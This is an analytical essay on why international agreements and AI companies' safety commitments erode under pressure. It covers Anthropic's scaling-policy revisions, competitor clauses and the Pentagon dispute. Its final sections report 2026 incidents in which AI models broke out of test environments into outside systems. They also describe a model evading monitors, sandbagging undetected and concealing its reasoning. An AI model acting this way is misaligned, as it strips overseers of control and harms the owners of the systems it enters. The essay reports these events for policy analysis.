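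The White House argued that the crisis in Berlin was a "pretext", in a statement held by The American Presidency Project. The pace of the tests partly supports this, because a series on that scale takes months to prepare. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that Khrushchev told weapons scientists of the decision in July, before the Wall went up but after the June demand. Tension over Berlin may therefore have influenced the decision, even if the events of August did not.

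Kennedy ordered underground tests within days, but the United States did not resume atmospheric testing until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series began. The Soviet Union gained a real lead by preparing in secret, even though everyone could detect its first explosion. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the moratorium as a partial success that then failed.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

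In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Messages between their leaders took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. Proposals for a US–China AI incident channel have since used it as a model. Neither side had to give up a weapon, and neither could gain much by breaking the agreement, so the hotline's success is weak evidence that rivals will keep promises that restrain them.

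The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Daily Item's *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone* (2013), an opinion column, links the treaty directly to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The dates make this plausible, and the crisis had shown Kennedy and Khrushchev how easily they could lose control of events.

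But in February 1960, according to Time, the United States had already proposed starting with a ban on atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union had refused. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public fear of radioactive fallout, which the new tests had increased. Both sides had also recently completed large test series, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China. Even after the Cuban missile crisis, the dispute over inspections continued for months, until Khrushchev accepted a ban that did not need them. The crisis probably brought the treaty forward, but it is hard to argue that the treaty depended on it.

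The treaty left out underground tests, so the parties never had to settle the dispute over inspections. The United States then carried out roughly 700 more tests and the Soviet Union almost 500. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The promise to stop all nuclear testing collapsed in 1961, and the 1963 treaty restored only the ban on atmospheric tests. That ban was stronger than the original promise because it was binding, and a party could leave only for exceptional reasons and with three months' notice.

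### How often international organizations end

Collapses are memorable, so three examples are weak evidence of how common they are. *What kills international organisations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) studied 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2006. By 2016, 216 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. The study included only organizations with a written charter, at least three member states and their own administration, such as a permanent secretariat. It counted an organization as dead if its treaty expired, its members dissolved it, it merged with or was replaced by another organization, or it fell into disuse for a long period, usually at least ten years.

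Nearly half of these deaths were mergers or replacements, after which some of the cooperation continued, so 39% is too high an estimate of how often cooperation collapsed. That figure also covers two centuries, so it is not the chance that an organization will fail in a given crisis. Most organizations survived even the 1940s, the decade of the Second World War. About 29% of existing organizations ended then, compared with 5% in the 1980s.

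Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that outside shocks such as wars and depressions were a leading immediate cause of organizations ending. Organizations that were new, had few members or lacked central structures were the most likely to succumb. Security organizations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. She warns that having more members may not be what protects an organization, because an effective organization attracts more members and might have survived anyway.

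None of the three agreements above would qualify for her sample. The ruble area's planned interstate bank never opened, the naval treaties created no secretariat, and the moratorium had no charter. Company safety policies and summit pledges on AI would not qualify either. Informal promises have no staff who want to preserve them, so they probably end more easily than formal organizations, but her data can't be used to measure the difference. An organization can also survive after its rules stop being enforced. In 2003, the EU's finance ministers ignored their duty to enforce the deficit limit, and the EU easily survived.

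The study is more useful for identifying warning signs. A new security agreement among a few AI powers, with no common institution, would have all the features the study links to early death.

### Why these agreements broke

| | Ruble area | Naval limits | Test moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of exit | High for oil importers, but Russia saved money | An arms race that Japan was likely to lose | Lost goodwill and renewed testing by rivals |
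| Visibility of cheating | Russia learned of new credit only after payments arrived | Number of battleships visible, weight easy to misreport | Atmospheric tests visible, preparations and small underground tests much less so |
| Common backstop | None, as Russia alone controlled the credit | None | None |
| Effect of the shock | Set Russia against the borrowers | Set Japan against the United States and Britain | Berlin divided the parties |

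Better monitoring would not have saved the naval limits, because Japan announced its departure two years ahead. It also would not have settled the dispute over who should control the ruble. It might have helped the moratorium if it had revealed Soviet preparations early enough for the United States to make its own and reduce the Soviet lead.

The harm from ending an agreement helps hold it together only if that harm would fall on the party thinking of leaving, and if that party recognizes it. Russia stood to gain from ending the ruble area. A naval race was against Japan's interests, but the officers who thought so had lost their influence by 1934. The conditions for failing forward listed earlier correctly predict that neither agreement would deepen, because each had a crucial member that did not expect a break-up to be worse for it than repairing the agreement.

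They fit nuclear testing less well. Leaving the moratorium was easy and no common body could act, yet a stronger, narrower agreement followed within two years. One difference is that the Cuban missile crisis threatened both governments with the same catastrophe, while the earlier shocks had set the parties against each other. Fear of a shared disaster may therefore partly replace a backstop, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, but a single case is weak evidence for this.

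The Partial Test Ban Treaty survived the 1973 Middle East war and the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, also without a backstop. Its parties could detect most violations from a distance, and they could keep developing warheads by testing underground. In the repeated-game model, this legal substitute kept the temptation to cheat low even when relations were at their worst, but it also meant the treaty did little to slow the arms race.

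## Company safety policies under pressure from rivals and governments

Unlike a treaty, a company's safety policy has only one party, which can rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the directors. Anthropic put nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026. It published them with a log of changes, so outsiders can follow a single promise from version to version as competition grew.

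### The pause promise of 2023

The first version sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously at a low level, and it required much better protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

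In the 2023 text, Anthropic also measured a model's danger against a world without other companies' advanced models, because otherwise each company could excuse itself by pointing to another. If rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one. The company did foresee loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe, but competition from an ordinary commercial rival would not have qualified.

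In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic described the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### Small lapses and looser rules

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy. Some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. European governments similarly rewrote a budget rule in 2005 after breaking it, and in both cases the new rule was arguably more sensible.

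In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a more important promise. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It announced the change, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels, but did so shortly before the promise would have come due. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 the company acknowledged that its higher levels were still largely undefined.

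Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated its ASL-3 protections. It no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, roughly employees who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater danger was many users getting around its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard to know whether Anthropic would have made it if its security had already met the old standard.

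Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still had strict rules for late safeguards. The company first had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't, it had to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to stop training any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

The footnote on competitors mentioned earlier let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival's weaker safeguards posed a serious risk to the world. The company would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for US regulation. These obligations were modest, and Anthropic itself would decide when to use the exception.

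### What the 2026 versions require

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company wrote that it cannot "commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". An appendix on competitors still includes a duty to delay. The table compares how the three texts treat a model that has crossed a threshold before its safeguards are ready.

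| Position of rivals | September 2023 | May 2025 | Since February 2026, for "highly capable" models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly behind | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Level, all with strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's protection matches theirs |
| Level or ahead, at least one with weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, or lower the requirements, acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | No duty to delay, but Anthropic must publish its reasons for going ahead |
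| Unclear | Pause | Pause | Anthropic uses its best judgment |

The appendix also covers the case where a rival has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

Under the 2023 rule, uncertainty about rivals did not affect whether Anthropic had to pause. Now it makes a required pause less likely, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have such a model or "strong evidence" that all who will can contain the risk. The second condition is hard to meet because every such rival has to qualify. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to show that its safeguards are strong. The chance that all five can do so is about 33%, so about two times in three at least one would fall short, and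 Anthropic would not have to delay under this condition.

The duty to delay also applies only to "highly capable" models, and a model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The ability to help a skilled team design a new biological weapon would not trigger the appendix. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a model with that ability. It recommends a higher standard for the industry but does not promise to wait until it has met that standard itself.

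If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals are taking similar risks, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve it. These requirements are a more detailed version of the penalty in the 2025 footnote. But the company no longer needs an escape clause, because it has no duty to pause in this case.

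### Changes since February

Four revisions followed within five months, and none restored the old pause commitment. Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, since nothing had ever prevented it from pausing by choice.

Other changes tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. Later that month the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's regular Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which modestly strengthened oversight. In May the company redefined its threshold for novel biological weapons. The old test was whether a model could significantly help an expert-backed team cause a catastrophe far worse than Covid-19. The new test counts weapons comparable to Covid-19, but only if the model can replace one of the few world-leading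 specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires the company to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, whereas all staff with regular clearance previously received them. Anthropic must also disclose every redaction in the public version. A smaller, less noticeable change loosened the requirements for internal review. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised comprehensive feedback on each report from "separate internal reviewers", but in version 3.4 it promises only "comprehensive internal feedback". The change log for April mentions a revision to how Anthropic uses internal feedback, but does not state that the reviewers no longer need to be separate.

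### How much a lone pause would achieve

Anthropic had hoped that when a model approached a dangerous threshold, it could put safeguards in place and use its evidence to convince governments and rivals to act too, but its tests were too ambiguous for this. Anthropic also reported that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level. The higher levels of its policy called for safeguards that no company can build alone. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by defining those levels loosely, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

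The political argument only partly supports Anthropic's conclusion. When governments are unlikely to regulate, a company that pauses has less reason to expect its rivals to follow. But voluntary promises are then also the main restraint left, so abandoning one does more damage.

Anthropic argues chiefly that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. How much a lone pause achieves depends on whether the dangers from different models overlap. Suppose five companies each have a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the danger is a terrorist who needs help from only one model, a pause by one company achieves almost nothing, because the terrorist will use another company's model. But if each model might independently escape its developer's control, one company's pause lowers the chance of at least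 one catastrophe from 9.6% to 7.8%. That reduction is nearly all of the 2% risk from the company's own model, and it doesn't depend on whether rivals also pause.

This benefit could disappear if, as Anthropic also fears, careful developers that pause lose their ability to do safety research and influence others. If the pausing developer's absence raised the risk from each of the other four models from 2% to 2.5%, the total would return to 9.6%. Nobody knows whether a pause would have an effect that large. Still, the example shows that the existence of rivals isn't enough to justify giving up the pause, particularly for loss of control. Anthropic nevertheless made its duty to delay conditional on rivals at the research-automation threshold, where loss of control is a large part of the danger. It kept unconditional safeguards against ordinary biological misuse, where the dangers from different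 models overlap most.

### A broken promise or an unkeepable one

Zvi Mowshowitz's list of commitments that Anthropic abandoned includes one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He asks how much Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to its promises, and notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, was not at the company when it made those promises. The complaint resembles the reverse of Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, in which people build houses because they expect the government to go back on its policy of not protecting them. Some researchers may have joined Anthropic, and some critics may have trusted it, because they believed its promise to pause, and they cannot get those years back now that the company has decided the promise was unwise.

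Karnofsky defended the revision in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was making commitments it could not later undo.

There is a good case that retracting the promise was better than keeping one Anthropic could not fulfil. Outsiders would have relied on a pause that was never going to happen. Anthropic's staff would also have had a reason to interpret ambiguous tests generously, which would have been much harder to see than an open retraction. These are good reasons for Anthropic to have changed the promise once it stopped believing in it, but they don't excuse letting people think the promise was firmer than it was.

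Anthropic also had options between a full pause and no duty. In the repeated-game model described earlier, parties that could not keep the whole of a duty in a crisis could still keep more than half of it. Anthropic could have promised a delay of, say, 60 days at each serious threshold, regardless of what its rivals did. This would have been a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, and outsiders could have checked the dates to see whether the company kept its promise.

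### The safeguards that stayed

The ASL-3 safeguards are the clearest case of the policy changing what Anthropic did. The company activated them in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold but had not established that it had. To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The security standard was meant to stop terrorists, criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, and Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on it.

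In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic kept these protections and promised to maintain or improve them whatever other companies do, although it may change the details. In September 2026 it judged that a new model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it released the general version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The commitment has held for about 18 months, at the slightly lower security standard set just before the activation, though Anthropic could keep it without much difficulty.

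Anthropic has also met some targets that it expressly declined to make binding. It aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could defeat its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Nonbinding public targets can evidently motivate a company when they agree with its plans, but they give no protection if the company later wants to act against them.

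### The research threshold in November 2026

The threshold relevant to the appendix was reached sooner than many people expected. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. For this to count, automated research must plausibly account for much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

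*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. In an early November version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 with the judgment, which it called uncertain, that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day it reported that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

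An outside review suggests that the call had been close for months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

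Anthropic had revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covers. The company clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. This narrowed the trigger at a convenient moment, but Anthropic published the change with its reasoning and still declared the threshold met four months later. By then, such a declaration no longer led automatically to a pause, which fits the company's complaint that the old pause rule discouraged declarations. Making the declaration in a prospectus may also have encouraged candour, because a company can be liable for misleading investors there.

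It is unclear what the policy then required. The appendix applies if Anthropic has built, or will imminently build, a highly capable model, and the filing does not identify the future models it refers to. Even if the appendix applied, Anthropic would need clear evidence that it was well ahead, or strong evidence that every close rival could contain the risk, and it probably had neither. The plans that do not depend on rivals still applied, including ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development and outside review of Anthropic's reports.

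The share sale adds to the pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, except by admitting outside evaluators, and that its business would lose to rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own research. A month later, Anthropic did act alone by pausing the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's recent steps as voluntary. He still considered halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

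### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals also made their safety commitments depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

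The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer. The company treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and warns that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. The framework sets no standard of evidence for changing the company's position and no procedure for announcing a change.

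| | What makes the duty depend on rivals | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Delay applies if Anthropic leads, or if all close rivals are careful | Evidence about rivals before the duty applies |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Requirements may fall after a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Evidence about rivals before the duty weakens |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Adoption may depend on similar practices elsewhere | No stated test |

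OpenAI's wording is the strictest, because the company's ordinary duty continues when the evidence is unclear. It also requires that a rival has already released a model, whereas Anthropic can take account of one that a rival will soon develop. But OpenAI's limit on overall risk may restrain it very little when it wants to use the clause, because a second dangerous model may add little risk if one is already available to anyone.

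One company's use of a competitor clause can also trigger another's. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, and Anthropic then has one more rival whose safeguards fall short. Naval powers had the same problem with the clause in the 1930 London treaty that let them respond to shipbuilding by countries outside the treaty. The clauses could instead strengthen safeguards if every leading company had safeguards that others could verify, since Anthropic would then have to match them. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, much depends on what each company expects of the others.

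Amodei thinks good practices spread through what he calls a race to the top. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. But the mechanism depends on recruits and customers noticing the difference, and it works best for practices that are inexpensive to copy. A long pause is expensive and unattractive to customers waiting for a better model.

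### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

The weaknesses extend beyond the three largest developers. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

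The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies could have improved a lot by copying each other, but even one that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

A low score does not prove that a company behaves dangerously, because the company may do more than it has written down. Some standards from older industries may also fit AI poorly. Nuclear engineers can use past records to estimate how often a valve fails, but nobody has a comparable record for AI models that help design weapons. The missing pause thresholds still matter, because a company that never specified when it would pause can keep going under competitive pressure without breaking any promise.

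The study scored the policies at one point in time, and a high score can be temporary. Anthropic's framework was among the best of the twelve, but two months later the company removed its pause commitment. Zhu's comparison of successive versions showed that outsiders also can't rely on companies to point out such changes. In one small example, Anthropic dropped its separate reviewers without pointing this out.

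### The Pentagon's demand

Governments can also pressure a company to drop a commitment. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later appeals court opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Though separate from the scaling policy, these contractual prohibitions were the same kind of commitment, because Anthropic had promised to withhold its models from certain uses.

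In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The department had made its demand before the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, and it enforced the demand during the war.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The restrictions also covered defense contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

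Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. xAI had already accepted the department's standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement within two days of Anthropic's decision. OpenAI's contract permitted use for all lawful purposes, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, maintained that it also protected the principles of no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. Its limits differed from Anthropic's mainly in relying heavily on existing law and the department's own policies, which a government can change.

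Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in northern California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Press Rundown reported that Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review.

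By the test used here, the two limits held. The department demanded that Anthropic give them up, and the company refused, even after it was penalized. The direct cost was bearable. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) gives revenue figures from the company's prospectus. Based on those figures, the whole contract was worth about 4.4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and 1.2% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Revenue in the quarter after the designation was almost 15 times what it was a year earlier. These figures leave out lost future contracts, lost customers among defense suppliers, legal costs and the risk of further retaliation, so the real cost was higher, though clearly not enough to stop the company's growth.

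On 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei, version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect. It dropped the unconditional commitment to pause because a company acting alone might achieve too little. The same reasoning could have justified giving in to the department, since Anthropic's limits kept Claude out of uses the company opposed but did not stop the department from buying other models. Anthropic still refused the department two days later, even though it was acting alone.

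One explanation is that losing a customer does a company much less harm than falling behind on every future model. The limits were also narrow and already in force. Everyone could see whether Anthropic had signed the new terms, while deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on tests that outsiders rarely see. Some promises are also about what a company refuses to take part in, even if others will do it instead. Anthropic may have felt more strongly about these two uses than about a pause whose benefits it had come to doubt.

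The appeals court's ruling makes future refusals financially riskier, because other companies now know that the department can exclude a supplier over this kind of dispute and win in court. In this case, the government used its authority against a company's safety limits rather than to support them. Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its revenue came from elsewhere. A developer that depended on defense contracts for a third of its income would have found the same two limits much harder to keep.

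## Company promises after the AI break-ins of 2026

In the Pentagon dispute, a government wanted a company to drop some of its limits. The next security shock came from AI companies' own products. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered outsiders' computer systems, mostly during tests of hacking ability that should have stayed inside closed environments. On the whole, the incidents made developers more cautious, but it is less clear how much of that caution came from the policies they had written in advance.

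### Who disclosed what, and when

The dates below come from Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, written for the Associated Press.

| Company | Whose systems | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, an AI company | By mid-July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three unnamed organizations | During past tests | 30 July |
| Meta | One company | During a past test | 5 August |
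| Google | Three companies | May | 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal inquired |
| OpenAI | An Australian government portal for health statistics | 18 June | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI | Several US government websites | Before a review of its agents' behavior | 25 September |

The last case was milder than the others. OpenAI's agents read public information in ways the company had not expected, but the company found no sign of a break-in.

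Outsiders know much more about when these events happened than when each company learned of them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI explained it. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and reported three cases nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Google's disclosure came at least 110 days after the events, and the Australian disclosure came 98 days after. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long.

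Irregular, an outside firm, ran the tests that went wrong at Meta and Google. Its spokesperson traced Meta's case to a problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A fault at one contractor could therefore affect several rival companies at once.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000. If the rate was the same for every run, a tester would need about 141,000 runs without a case to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than that. Most runs probably had no route to the internet, so the rate among those that did must have been much higher. Still, a company that checked a few hundred runs by hand would almost certainly have found nothing, which may explain why companies found so many cases only when they searched their old records.

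The delays did not clearly break any written duty. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises information about test results for major releases but makes no comparable promise about incidents during testing. California's act requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within fifteen days, but most of its definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, which these cases do not seem to have caused. The companies largely improvised their disclosure practices, and they made the slowest disclosures under pressure from a newspaper and a head of government.

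### What the "Critical" rating required

OpenAI responded most drastically and had the most specific written rules, but none of them required it to stop training after the Hugging Face incident. Its framework demanded strong security for models with "High" cyber capability, and safeguards against misaligned behavior (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in "large-scale internal deployment". But the break-in happened during an evaluation, with safeguards deliberately lowered. OpenAI later said its monitoring had focused on its internal coding agents and largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

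OpenAI had warned of the general danger in its April 2025 framework, which said that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, praised the framework for taking misalignment during internal use seriously, but objected that its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This was a known gap of the kind the failing-forward thesis requires.

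The two-week training pause was therefore improvised, as was the longer hold on OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also stressed it was not simply reacting to the Hugging Face break-in. The early results from Astra arrived within weeks of the break-in, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two.

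Astra did trigger written duties. The table compares the April 2025 text with what OpenAI did.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold | Tightened controls on 7 August, before the formal rating | Held |
| "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard | Paused the Astra work that fell short of new controls and continued the rest | Held on a lenient reading |
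| Sufficiently minimize the risks during development | Added isolation, monitoring and alignment tests, and judged the result itself | Held, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Rated Astra Critical while still citing the old text | Missed |

The instruction to halt is the hardest to judge. The framework describes a High standard in an appendix but contains no Critical one. Taken literally, the instruction would have stopped all further development at the first Critical model until somebody wrote that standard. OpenAI never stopped everything. On 28 August it restarted the paused large run for future versions of Astra, and four days later it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level.

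OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt begins only when a model has reached the threshold. On 7 August it had said only that it couldn't rule this out, and by 1 September it had stricter requirements in place. On this reading, OpenAI was never required to halt. This is a fair reading of the words, but it leaves the rule with very little force, because OpenAI chooses when to rate a model and can wait until the safeguards are ready.

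A better defense of OpenAI is that it served the rule's purpose, which was to keep a dangerous model from developing further without adequate protection. The company suspended the work that lacked such protection. It also accepted new monitoring that, by its own estimate, adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored. OpenAI fulfilled the duty in substance, though in a weaker form than the wording suggested.

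On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but when it rated Astra on 1 September, it still linked to the 2025 version. The missed update matters because OpenAI had described its Critical standard only in company posts, which are harder to compare from one version to the next than a formal policy with a change log.

OpenAI (2026) explained in a separate Frontier Governance Framework how its practices meet California's act and the EU code. It kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A state attorney general would probably find it harder to enforce a rule that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

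Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, raised the more basic objection that a stronger model would now depend on the same kind of containment that had kept failing. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the August announcement.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the rating, and published some evidence that its safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 59% of the time, so OpenAI also relied on separate filters and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

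OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests. OpenAI says Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it. The framework had anticipated this and suggested, as a potential response but not a requirement, that the safety case for a High or Critical model should hold up even if the model can undermine its safeguards.

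OpenAI answered that Astra is less likely than Sol to break the rules, though better able to hide it. That may well be true, but the evidence comes from tests of what the model tends to do, which are least reliable for a model that can conceal its reasoning. The decision to release Astra complied with the written policy, which leaves that judgment to OpenAI.

### A second pause, and a stricter rule

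In its August post, OpenAI had described a commitment more specific than any in the framework. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that no single failure would give a model unauthorized internet access.

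On 20 September, a misconfiguration briefly gave an internal research model limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report that misprints the date as 2 September. The company announced a pause in training on 26 September, the day after it disclosed the visits to US government websites.

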